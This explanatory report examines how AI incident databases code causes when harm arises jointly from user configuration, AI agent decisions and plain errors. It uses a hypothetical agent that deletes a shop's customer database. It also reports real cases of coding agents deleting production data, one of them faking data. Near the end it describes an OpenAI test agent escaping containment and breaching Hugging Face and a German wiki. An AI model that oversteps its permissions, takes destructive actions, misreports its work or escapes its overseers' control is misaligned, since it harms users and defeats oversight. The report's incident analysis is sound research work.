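# How AI incident databases classify harms caused jointly by users, agents and errors

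## Incident databases, AI agents and harms with several causes

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Editors, and increasingly language models, build the records from news stories, court filings and company statements, and sort them by the kind of system, the people harmed, the type of harm and often the cause. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where shared accident reports have helped engineers and regulators prevent repeat accidents. Sorting by cause is difficult when an event has several causes, as events involving AI agents often do.

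An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps by acting on other software. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions and leaves a person to act on the answers, an agent can take some actions itself, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to use the label only where there is evidence of consequential, multi-step action through tools, permissions or delegated authority. They do not accept a vendor's use of the word "agentic" or mere access to a tool as sufficient.

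A record is a database's entry for one event. It consists of fields, each holding a particular piece of information such as the date, the developer or the harm. Some fields take free text, some take several values from a fixed list, and some take exactly one. A taxonomy is a fixed list of categories with their definitions. A single-cause field accepts only one value for the cause of an incident.

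Four collections matter most here. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on human editors who review submissions from the public; by September 2026 the newest records on the AI Incident Database home page had numbers close to 1,700. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models pick out its entries from a feed of world news, and the OECD site listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards in the autumn of 2026. The AIAAIC Repository (the letters stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an open resource independent of government and industry, as the OECD's *Catalogue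 of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker collects no events of its own. It takes reports from the AIID and has a language model classify them by risk, cause and severity, about 1,600 incidents so far according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

### What counts as an incident

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions that the OECD uses. An AI incident is a circumstance, an event or a series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system. The harm must be one of four kinds: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.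 Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a company that loses money because an agent wiped its data has had an incident. An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms, so near misses are classed as hazards rather than incidents.

The wording allows for harms with several causes. "Indirectly" covers events where people or other software came between the AI system and the damage. "Use" includes misuse, intentional or not. Because development, use and malfunction are joined by "or", an event can qualify without anyone deciding which of them mattered most.

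The AIID's definition is broader. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated", meaning that it played an important role in the chain of events. An allegation in a public source is enough, and near harm goes into the same category as harm. However, an event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this condition, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The AIID would therefore normally exclude a case in which an agent's built-in safeguard blocks a disastrous command, while the OECD's wording allows the same event to be called a hazard.

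AIAAIC's definition also includes potential harm. As quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it covers sudden, publicly known events that amount to some kind of crisis, emergency, loss or disruption. Sidhu and colleagues point out that repositories with different definitions may capture different events. Totals from two databases can therefore differ even before causes are coded.

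### Three contributions to one harm

When an agent does damage, up to three kinds of cause are usually worth separating. Configuration covers the permissions, credentials, instructions, approval steps and backups that a user or deployer set up beforehand. A deployer is the person or organisation that puts a system to work. An agent decision is an action the agent selected itself, without a person choosing it at that moment. A plain error is an unintended mistake or defect, such as a wrong file path or a missing check, and can come from a person, a model or the surrounding software.

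In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to repair a fault on her website. She gives it an administrator's credential that also allows it to delete the customer database. During the repair, the agent finds that the website and the database do not match, and decides that the quickest fix is to delete the database and build a new one. The hosting company's software is supposed to require the account holder's confirmation before it deletes live data, but a programmer forgot to add that check to the command the agent used, so the deletion goes through and the customer records are lost.

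To find what caused a loss, lawyers and accident investigators commonly begin with a "but-for" test, in which they ask whether the loss would have happened without a given factor. Atherton and McGregor give AIID editors a version of this test for deciding whether an AI system played any part in an incident. The editor considers whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The test works equally well when applied to each contributing factor separately.

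The delete command would have failed if the key had only allowed editing web pages. The records would still exist if the agent had stopped to ask or chosen another repair. If the programmer had included the check, the owner would have seen a request to confirm and presumably refused it. The configuration, the agent decision and the plain error are therefore all causes. This makes the case a jointly caused harm, which is one where at least two of the three contributed and each contribution was needed for the harm to happen as it did.

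The test does not rank the three causes. Without any one of them, the whole loss would disappear, so in a sense each accounts for all of it, and assigning 40 percent to the owner and 35 percent to the agent makes no sense. A coder who has to name a main cause must use another standard, such as which event came last, which was most unusual or which would be cheapest to prevent. Two careful coders who agree on every fact of the shop owner's case can therefore name different main causes.

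A contributing factor is slightly broader, since it also includes conditions without which the harm would have been smaller. If the owner had no recent backup, for example, that would be a contributing factor. A backup would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have let the owner restore the data in an afternoon.

The but-for test has known weaknesses. It admits too many causes, since even the owner's decision to open a shop passes, so in practice investigators keep to conditions that somebody could reasonably have changed. It can also miss real causes. If a faulty script was going to erase the same records an hour later, the agent's deletion seems to have made no difference. The phrase "in substantially the same way" resolves much of that problem, because the script would have caused the loss by a different route. The test's results also depend on details that a news story may leave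 out. For example, the missing check might not have mattered if the agent could have typed the confirmation itself.

The three contributions are also not always easy to separate. If the owner had knowingly switched off the confirmation, its absence would count as configuration, but a programmer forgot to include it, so it is an error. A key that grants too much access because someone ticked the wrong box is both configuration and error. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) puts incorrect system configuration under operator error, which is reasonable for a slip but fits badly when the operator deliberately granted wide access to save time. An agent's decision can also contain an error, as when an agent chooses to delete a temporary folder but writes the path of a different one.

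### Two meanings of misuse

The word "misuse" causes much of the confusion in this area because two research traditions use it differently. In writing on AI security, it generally means malicious use. Atherton and McGregor describe misuse as a person or organisation intentionally using AI to cause or facilitate harm. Their example is a scam that uses a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic recording), where the tool may have worked exactly as its maker designed it.

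Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, uses "misuse" in an older sense that doesn't involve any intent to harm. Writing about automation in general in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. They used "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms, and "abuse" for automating a task without due regard for the effects on the people who must work alongside the machine.

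The shop owner did not misuse the agent in the first sense, but she may have in the second if she handed over the key and stopped watching because earlier jobs had gone well. If a manager had told her to run the agent unattended, that instruction would be closer to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

OECD documents combine the two senses of "misuse". Perset and Aranda include both intentional and unintentional misuse under "use", and Perset and colleagues have a single category called "overreliance and intentional misuse". Examples in that category include a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. These problems call for quite different remedies. It is clearer to keep "misuse" for use that is meant to do harm or that breaks the system's rules, and to name careless use and over-reliance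 separately.

"Malfunction" means that an AI system failed to do what it was meant to do. The shop owner's agent executed its commands without a technical fault, so whether it malfunctioned depends on what one thinks it was meant to do. If its job included leaving customer data alone, it malfunctioned.

### Cause, harm type and blame

A cause explains why an event happened. A harm type is the kind of damage that resulted, and blame is a judgment about who ought to have acted otherwise. In the invented case, the causes are the administrator key, the agent's choice and the missing check, and the harm type is damage to property. These facts don't settle blame, which might depend on whether the agent's maker had warned users against such keys, or on what the hosting company had promised its customers. An owner who followed the maker's setup instructions would still be a cause of the loss but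 might not deserve blame for it.

Sidhu and colleagues separate taxonomies of why an incident occurred from taxonomies of what harm it did. They class the domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, as a harm taxonomy, but only some of its categories describe harms. On the AI Incident Database page for that taxonomy, the two largest groups, "Malicious Actors & Misuse" (283 incidents) and "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" (261), describe causes, while "Discrimination and Toxicity" (219) and "Misinformation" (109) describe harms. A fabricated video that a malicious campaigner spreads to mislead voters fits both "Malicious Actors & Misuse" and "Misinformation". If the coder may choose only one, the choice changes the apparent size of both problems.

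Words like "responsible" can imply blame. An older taxonomy on the AI Incident Database site has a field for the "party responsible for AI system", in which Google appears 19 times and Amazon 7. The field's definition covers parties with operational control over the system, but a reader who sees only the label and the number could easily take them as a finding of blame. Atherton and McGregor warn against such readings, writing that an incident title is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation.

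### What people do with the counts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several uses for incident records, including preventing repeats of past harms, identifying new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues that knowing the types and frequencies of incidents should help governments write better rules. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the tracker's results have reached a wider public through the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine.

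Counts by cause bear most directly on what to do next. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists among its main trends that the share of incidents caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, as has the share attributed to humans rather than AI. A regulator who takes that at face value would worry about fraudsters and propagandists, and would favour identity checks, content filters and tests of whether a model will help a criminal. Some of that would be right, since scams and deepfakes make up much of what the press reports. But if a coder enters the shop owner's loss under "human" because the owner supplied the key, the case adds to the evidence for training users. It then doesn't inform a developer's decision about whether to pay for tests of how an agent behaves when it has more power than its task requires.

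## The cause fields of the AI Incident Database

Suppose a newspaper reports the shop owner's loss and a reader sends the article to the AIID. The AIID's editors will record the people, companies and systems involved, but they have no field for the cause. Researchers have coded causes afterwards for parts of the database, using optional taxonomies.

### From news article to record

The AIID separates reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as an article, a court filing or a company's own account of what went wrong. An incident record is the editors' short summary of the event behind the reports. The person who submits an article enters its web address, title, authors, dates and full text, and marks it as either an incident or an "issue", the AIID's word for a hazard that has not yet led to a qualifying event. An editor then searches for an existing record of the same event.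 If there is one, the editor adds the article to it, so a second newspaper's story and a later court filing about the same event share one incident number.

Before opening a new record, an editor checks five conditions set by Atherton and McGregor: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. Jointly caused harms easily meet the causal condition, because the system "need not be the sole or dominant cause". Atherton and McGregor add that developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users may share responsibility.

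The editor then writes a title and a neutral description, normally one paragraph of about 500 characters. If an agent was involved, the description should state what authority it exercised, such as deleting files or starting transactions. Editors should leave out their own interpretation of anyone's intent and any technical claim that the sources do not establish. A good description of the shop owner's case could still mention the administrator key, the agent's choice and the missing check, but researchers couldn't count these details until somebody coded the text.

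Atherton and McGregor also suggest three "lenses" for analyzing an event: misuse, failure and security. The security lens covers attackers who exploit a vulnerability or an unsafe permission structure. The lenses may overlap, and the record has no fields for them.

Causes affect the basic record only when AIID editors decide whether a new event is a "variant" of a known incident. A variant involves the same system and has substantially similar causes and harms. If the same agent erased a second shop's database, an editor would have to decide whether the causes were similar enough. If the second owner had granted only narrow access and the agent had got around that limit, the mechanism would differ. Atherton and McGregor recommend linking such events as related incidents instead.

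### Developers, deployers, harmed parties and systems

Editors sort the participants in an incident into four fields, each of which can hold several entries. The developer is whoever built, trained or supplied the AI system. The deployer is whoever "selected, operated, authorized, implemented, or intentionally used" it in the event. The other two fields list the harmed or nearly harmed parties and the implicated systems, which can include ordinary software as well as AI. Where they can, editors pair a specific name with a reusable class, such as a named law firm with "law firms", so that researchers can compare records.

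In the shop owner's case, the agent's maker would be listed as the developer. The owner would be listed twice, as the deployer and as a harmed party alongside her customers. The implicated systems would be the named agent, the class "AI agent systems" and probably the hosting company's platform. The hosting company has no obvious place because it neither built nor used the agent, even though its programmer's omission was one of the three causes.

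The four fields therefore show who took part but not what each party did. An owner who hands over an administrator key and one who grants read-only access are both deployers. A fraudster who clones a voice is also a deployer, because the AIID puts attackers in the same field as employers and schools. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a high count for a company may come from a broad range of products or from tagging habits. Older records may also list no implicated systems, because editors who amend a record for some other reason do not have to research them. A search for the agent class can therefore miss early agent incidents.

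### Why there are several taxonomies

In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) explained that the AIID "does not offer one canonical source of truth". People can have good reasons to classify the same incident differently, so the database lets several groups attach their own classifications to the same records. Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement, arguing that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction because legal duties depend on them, whereas several taxonomies can usefully coexist if they answer different questions.

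The disadvantage is that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the full database, as Sidhu and colleagues note. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents. Of these, 214 (less than 29 percent) had classifications in the taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and 188 (about a quarter) in the other main taxonomy. CSET reports that it annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. It has since discontinued the work, so its codes do not cover the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

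### The CSET harm taxonomy

CSET's taxonomy is mainly about harm. Its annotators record whether anyone suffered injury, financial loss or damage, whether the incident involved discrimination or a violation of rights, how many people died, and who or what was affected. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, which serves as a codebook, two annotators classify every incident independently. Colleagues then review the annotations, and a random selection gets a further quality check before publication.

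Three of the fields relate closely to cause. In the first, annotators answer yes, no or maybe to whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked to the adverse outcome". A yes means that the system's behaviour was part of the chain of harm and that the harm might not have happened if the system had acted differently. The second records whether someone designed the system to do harm. The last records one of three autonomy levels. At the first level, the system operates without simultaneous human oversight; at the second, a person can watch and override it in real time; and at the third, it only supplies information that a person chooses to act on.

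Some fields accept several entries, including the sector, the kinds of input data and the grounds on which harm fell unevenly, but the autonomy field accepts only one level. The shop owner's agent would be at the first level if it worked unattended and at the second if she could have watched and stopped it. The autonomy level is the closest the CSET taxonomy comes to recording configuration. It has no field for the breadth of the agent's permissions or the state of the backups. An annotator could mention the administrator key and the missing check only in the free-text notes.

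That gap was partly deliberate. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) require a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm, but the system does not have to be the only cause, and they intentionally leave the manner of its involvement undefined. They do not count a 2017 accident in Delhi as an AI harm, because the driverless metro train hit a wall after staff failed to apply its brakes following a maintenance check, and its AI functions played no part. They do count a 2018 accident in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its AI model struggled to classify people who cross outside a crosswalk as pedestrians. The taxonomy can therefore separate harms that involve AI from harms that don't, but it cannot distinguish AI harms that also needed a human slip from those that did not.

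### Goals, Methods and Failures

The second taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers causes, but only technical ones. Its annotators record what a system was for, how its makers built it, and which technical failures led to the harm. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page has separate fields for "known" technical failures, where the failure "almost certainly contributes" to the incident, and "potential" ones, where it "probably contributes". Annotators support each label with passages from the news reports and can add a comment explaining their reasoning.

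GMF uses multi-label coding, so an incident can have more than one cause. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor tried GMF on 41 incidents and assigned an average of 3.78 technical failure causes to each. A little under half of all the annotations were "known" and the rest were "potential". As an example of failures that work together, they describe a system with a bias that comes from its data, which engineers can't diagnose or correct because the model is too opaque.

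Their worked example also shows a limit of GMF. Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The annotators gave "translation" as the system's goal, and "distributional bias" and "limited training data" as failure causes. The harm also required the police to decide to arrest him based on a social media post, but GMF has no label for that decision. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge the limit, writing that incidents are "typically multi-faceted in their causes", and that they had applied the labels from the perspective of machine learning engineers and planned to add others.

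For the shop owner's case, the nearest existing label may be "Unsafe Exposure or Access", which was the second most common known failure on the AIID's page, with 47 incidents. A coder could combine it with a label for the agent's poor choice. GMF would then record two of the three contributions, but not the owner's part in granting the access. Paeth and colleagues describe a related difficulty with malicious use. A deepfake can do harm without any technical failure, so a coder would have nothing to enter in a list of technical failures.

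### The MIT fields

The third taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. It has three causal fields (Entity, Intent and Timing) and a Domain field for the kind of risk. The causal fields are single-cause fields or similar to them. The figures below come from the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page in July 2026, when it covered 988 incidents. The counts in each field add up to 988, so every incident has one value per field.

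| Field | Value | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 70.7% |
| Entity | Human | 281 | 28.4% |
| Entity | Other | 8 | 0.8% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 56.7% |
| Intent | Intentional | 416 | 42.1% |
| Intent | Other | 12 | 1.2% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 | 97.0% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 22 | 2.2% |
| Timing | Other | 8 | 0.8% |

The Entity field records "which, if any, entity is presented as the main cause of the risk". Its value is AI if the risk arises from "decisions or actions made by the AI system itself", and human if it arises from human actions such as "choosing poor training data, intentional malicious design, or improper use". The shop owner's loss fits both descriptions, because the agent decided to delete the database and the owner arguably used the agent improperly by giving it a key that allowed this, so the coder has to decide which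 was the main cause.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the MIT taxonomy was made for classifying risks, not incidents. A coder sorting statements about risk in published documents can sensibly ask how each document presents the risk. When the coder is classifying incidents, the word "presented" makes the label depend on how journalists told the story. An article headed "AI agent wipes shop's customer records" presents the agent as the main cause, while one headed "Shop owner gave AI the master key" presents the owner as the main cause, even if the two articles agree on every fact.

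The introduction to the MIT page calls Entity "the entity responsible for the risk", which is a stronger claim than the definition supports. The phrase also fits poorly with the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), under which categories should describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties".

In the Entity field, "Other" is for cases where "the focal entity is not a human or AI or is ambiguous". The example is a statement that the chain of tools used to develop language models could bring threats, without specifying whether a human or an AI would exploit it. The rules for Intent and Timing are clearer, because their "Other" explicitly includes risks that may occur both intentionally and unintentionally, or both before and after deployment. Entity's definition doesn't explicitly include a human and an AI acting together. All three contributions to the shop owner's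 case are known, so it isn't ambiguous in the ordinary sense, and a careful coder could reasonably conclude that "Other" doesn't apply.

A coder who sees three causes and considers one the most important will choose AI or human, and the field does not record the other two. The 8 incidents under "Other", 0.8 percent of the total, therefore do not show that joint causation is rare. They are also not a count of joint causes, because "Other" includes cases where neither a human nor an AI is the focus.

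Intent records whether the risk is presented as "an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". When an agent is involved, it is often unclear whose goal this means. The shop owner's agent deleted the database deliberately, as a step towards repairing the website, so for the agent the deletion was an expected outcome. The owner neither expected nor wanted it. Most coders would probably choose "unintentional", but the definition doesn't require that choice.

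The totals also show that at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must be coded "AI" under Entity, because only 289 incidents are coded human or other. Most of these probably don't involve a machine that set out to do harm. One of the definition's examples of AI as the source is "generating harmful content", so a coder can put a fraudster's deepfake under AI and still call it intentional. The 699 incidents under AI are therefore not a count of agent decisions, or even of AI failures.

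The timing field adds little information about incidents involving agents. Deployment here means use by end users, and almost every harm reported in newspapers happens after that point. The programmer who forgot the hosting company's check made that mistake before deployment, but the incident as a whole would be classified as post-deployment.

The coder again has to choose between plausible options in the Domain field and its subdomains. "Lack of capability or robustness" would suit the shop owner's case if the coder thinks the agent was just unreliable. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" would also suit it, since the definition covers systems that act in conflict with their users' goals. "Overreliance and unsafe use" might fit if the coder looks mainly at the owner. "Lack of capability or robustness" has 253 of the 261 incidents in the group for AI safety,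 failures and limitations. The group's four other subdomains, including the one on conflicting goals, share about eight. The totals do not show whether capability failures are really that much more common or coders tend to treat unwelcome behaviour as a lack of capability.

### How a language model assigns the MIT labels

The MIT labels are machine-generated. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original tool, which sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in two steps. The model first read the raw reports, summarised the incident, identified the harms and chose the domain, subdomain and causal labels. It then rated the severity of each harm. The tool stored a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information.

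Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong severity ratings. In the second step, the model received only structured information about the harms. But it chose the causal labels in the first step, from articles that still contained their headlines, quotations and opinions, so commentary could affect those labels too. Entity is defined by how a report presents the cause, so some influence from the framing is expected. But a story that blames the user in its headline and describes an agent's strange decision in its ninth paragraph could easily lead the model to choose "human".

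The confidence rating does not solve this, because it shows whether the reports had enough detail for a reliable classification, and a detailed report can still describe three causes of equal weight. The stored justifications are more useful because a reader who doubts a label can check what the model relied on.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, Arcola AI now builds and runs the pipeline. The repository's own tracker showed about half of its roughly 1,600 incidents tagged as intentional in November 2026, while the AIID's page showed 42.1 percent of 988 incidents in July. Newer incidents, changes to the classifier or both could explain the difference, and anyone who cites a share needs to state which version it comes from.

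The tracker also has a page for each incident, where the MIT AI Risk Repository gives "a list of possible causes identified by the model". The list for the shop owner's case might well include the key and the missing check, but the case would still appear only once in each of the Entity and Intent charts.

### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET examined cause again after its annotation work had ended. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) searched more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated for recurring patterns in the chain of events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, so Hoffmann then tested the patterns on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID.

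The resulting six mechanisms fall into two groups. The intentional ones are harm by design, where a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose; misuse, where a user does harm against the developer's intentions; and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, such as errors, malfunctions and bias; failures of human oversight, where people and machines fail as a team; and integration harm, where a system works properly but does damage because its setting is unsuitable.

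A jointly caused agent harm like the shop owner's would go into the unintentional group, since nobody involved wanted the records to disappear. It could fit all three mechanisms in that group. The developer, deployer and user did not expect the deletion, so it fits Hoffmann's broad definition of an AI failure. If the owner was supposed to supervise the agent and didn't, it was also a failure of oversight. It also resembles integration harm, because the agent would have been harmless with limited access but did damage with an administrator key. The hosting company's missing check is harder to place, because none of the six mechanisms covers defects in ordinary software.

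Hoffmann's coding allows several mechanisms to contribute to one incident, so the totals for the sample do not add up to 200. AI failures were the most common, with 89 incidents. Hoffmann notes that poor model performance and failed oversight can occur together, and that attackers often target AI systems to misuse them. An incident can even fall into both groups. If a stranger planted instructions on the shop's website and the agent followed them, the incident would involve an intentional attack and an unintentional failure to limit the agent's access.

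The division by intent fits incidents involving agents less well than the six mechanisms do. Hoffmann calls intentionality a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm between the two ends, and treats edge cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. An owner who gave an agent wide access by mistake would therefore be grouped with one who did so to save time, although a clearer settings page would probably prevent only the mistake.

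Hoffmann separates the mechanisms mainly because their remedies differ. Security measures may reduce misuse and attacks but don't address integration harm, and better performance tests reduce AI failures without correcting weak oversight. By that reasoning, a jointly caused harm should carry several codes, because each code points to a different way of preventing it.

### Why the designers kept the fields simple

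People who design incident taxonomies have good reasons to keep them small. Hoffmann and Frase assessed every element of their framework against two competing aims: adding detail that captures what is particular about an incident, and grouping similar incidents so that analysts can count them. They also wanted results from different databases to be comparable, which is hard if each group invents its own long list. The AIID's taxonomy policy calls for a "reasonable number of categories", with definitions clear enough to settle disputes and, ideally, a way to translate them into other taxonomies. Pittaras and McGregor report that coding an incident in GMF, which has an open vocabulary, took 20 to 30 minutes when annotators had to create new labels and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed.

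Another reason is the lack of detail in incident reports. The AIID depends mostly on public sources, and Paeth and colleagues note that some facts are unavailable to its editors and others are lost for good, for instance because nobody kept the logs. They add that a but-for test depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. At CSET, Hoffmann and Frase stopped separating actual from potential harm for intangible harms such as discrimination, partly because AIID reports often did not contain enough information.

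Mylius used a language model because the number of incidents could soon exceed what human coders can handle, and because a model can reclassify old records whenever a taxonomy changes. The record of the other two taxonomies supports his choice, since human annotators applied them to a few hundred incidents at most, far fewer than the model has labelled.

These are strong arguments for short lists of well-defined categories, but much weaker arguments for allowing only one answer. Reports with little detail may even be a reason to allow several, because a coder needs only one fact to record that an owner granted wide access, but has to know and weigh all the contributions to name the main cause. Comparable figures don't require a single answer either, since CSET obtained them from separate questions answered yes, no or maybe. The number of incidents also matters little once a model reads the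 reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker already rates every incident on 13 types of harm and can count one incident under several of them.

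## How the OECD monitor and AIAAIC build their records

According to the OECD, its monitor, AIM, selects events to record without a human editor. Software finds the events, and language models judge whether they qualify, write the summaries and fill in the fields. AIM has no field for causes, so nobody has to put the shop owner's loss under "AI" or "human". AIAAIC depends on people to collect its cases, but its fields also give little information about cause.

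### From the day's news to an entry

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes only events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition, about 1,000 a day. According to the OECD, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model, reads each event's summary and filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.

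The same two models also classify each article separately, based on its content. If the most common label among the articles differs from the event's label, AIM uses the articles' label. Suppose three newspapers cover the shop owner's loss. If two report that the hosting company expects to restore the records, and only the third reports that they are gone, the event could change from an incident to a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies, AIM drops the event. This vote protects against misleading summaries, but it gives every article the same weight, regardless of how much its reporter knew.

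A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which AIM chooses from different outlets by each outlet's ranking in its own country. Finally, software scores how similar the new summary is in meaning to those of existing entries. The model then checks whether the new event belongs with any of the ten closest matches. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

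The OECD's description of the *AIM* gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards it records each day, around 10 and around 30. The *AIM* search page listed about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, and the OECD listed about 19,672 in early December, an increase of roughly 25 a day. The models therefore accept only 2 or 3 percent of the AI events they process. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

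### What an entry contains

An entry in the OECD monitor has a title, a date, usually a country, and a summary of a few sentences. Its fields cover the industries, affected stakeholders, harm types and OECD principles at stake, such as safety or accountability. Many entries also give the business function and the AI system's task, for example "content generation" or "goal-driven organisation". Most of these fields can hold several values. A machine-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard appears below them, followed by the news articles.

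The shop owner's case would probably have "Economic/Property" as its harm type, businesses and consumers as its stakeholders, and "goal-driven organisation" as its task. The administrator key, the agent's choice and the missing check would have no field of their own, so they could appear only in the summary or the explanation.

Sometimes the text describes a joint cause. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how a company founder's coding agent deleted a live database and its backups. The summary attributes the loss to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards", and the explanation mentions the lack of manual review and backup validation. These details are informative, but a researcher who wants to count similar cases has to search thousands of short texts.

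The explanations are also poorly suited to that search. The model writes them to justify the label, which depends on whether an AI system led to harm and hardly at all on the breadth of a user's permissions. The summary of the OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026) attributes deleted data and unauthorised purchases to "excessive permissions", but the explanation mentions only the agents' autonomous actions. Searches of the explanations will therefore probably find agent decisions more often than configuration. That entry also combines several losses in one record, so the number of entries is not the number of events.

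### Development, use or malfunction

The OECD's phrase "development, use or malfunction" works well as a test for inclusion because any one of the three is enough. The model can include the shop owner's case without determining whether her agent malfunctioned. But AIM stores only the result and has no field for which of the three applied, so two incidents with the same label may have qualified for different reasons.

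The explanations often name a reason, but not in consistent terms. For three OECD records of AI systems deleting databases, the model's explanations use "autonomous decision" for *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), "malfunction and misuse" for *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), and "malfunction and misalignment" for *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Misalignment here means that the OpenAI model misread its users' instructions and permissions. The facts of the three cases differ, so the right terms for them might differ too, but without a fixed list of terms, a reader can't tell whether different wording reflects a different cause.

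### Causes that emerge later

AIM runs daily and processes events from one to four days earlier. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that articles published after that are likely to become a separate event. The model writes the summary and fills in the fields when AIM adds the entry, and the OECD describes no later step for revising them.

Finding the cause of an agent incident can easily take longer than four days. The shop's hosting company might need two weeks to discover that its programmer forgot the confirmation check. An AIID editor could add that finding to the existing incident record. In AIM, a newspaper story about the discovery might create a second entry, or the software might group the story with the first entry, whose summary would presumably stay the same.

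The story might also never appear in AIM. In recent entries, the model's explanations refer to a category called "Complementary Information", which covers responses to earlier incidents and updates on them. The OECD's methodology doesn't mention this category, and the public list contains only incidents and hazards. AIM probably leaves complementary articles out, and if so, it may exclude much of the reporting that establishes causes.

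Later reporting can lead AIM to record the same event more than once. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools. AIM first recorded the attack on 25 July, in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), as an incident caused by "malfunction and unauthorized use". Three days later it added the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), which includes a second victim and gives the cause as "malfunction and misuse".

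The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) appeared on 31 July. AIM labelled this entry a hazard on the grounds that no direct harm had occurred, although the entry's summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and Modal. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which appeared on 6 September, combines the Hugging Face attack with the takeover of a German programming site. Its explanation again refers to "malfunction and misuse".

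The later entries contain new facts, so they aren't simple duplicates, but a count of labels would still include three incidents and one hazard that all cover the same attack. The word "misuse" is also a problem. Two entries use it, but neither identifies a person who misused the agents, and the model seems to apply the word to what the agents themselves did. This meaning differs from both malicious use and over-reliance, and a search for "misuse" would mix all three.

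### The autonomy level

Some AIM entries give an autonomy level, which is the monitor's closest equivalent to a field for human involvement. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, describes the OECD's four levels. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves, and at the third, it acts unless a person steps in. At the highest, it acts without human involvement.

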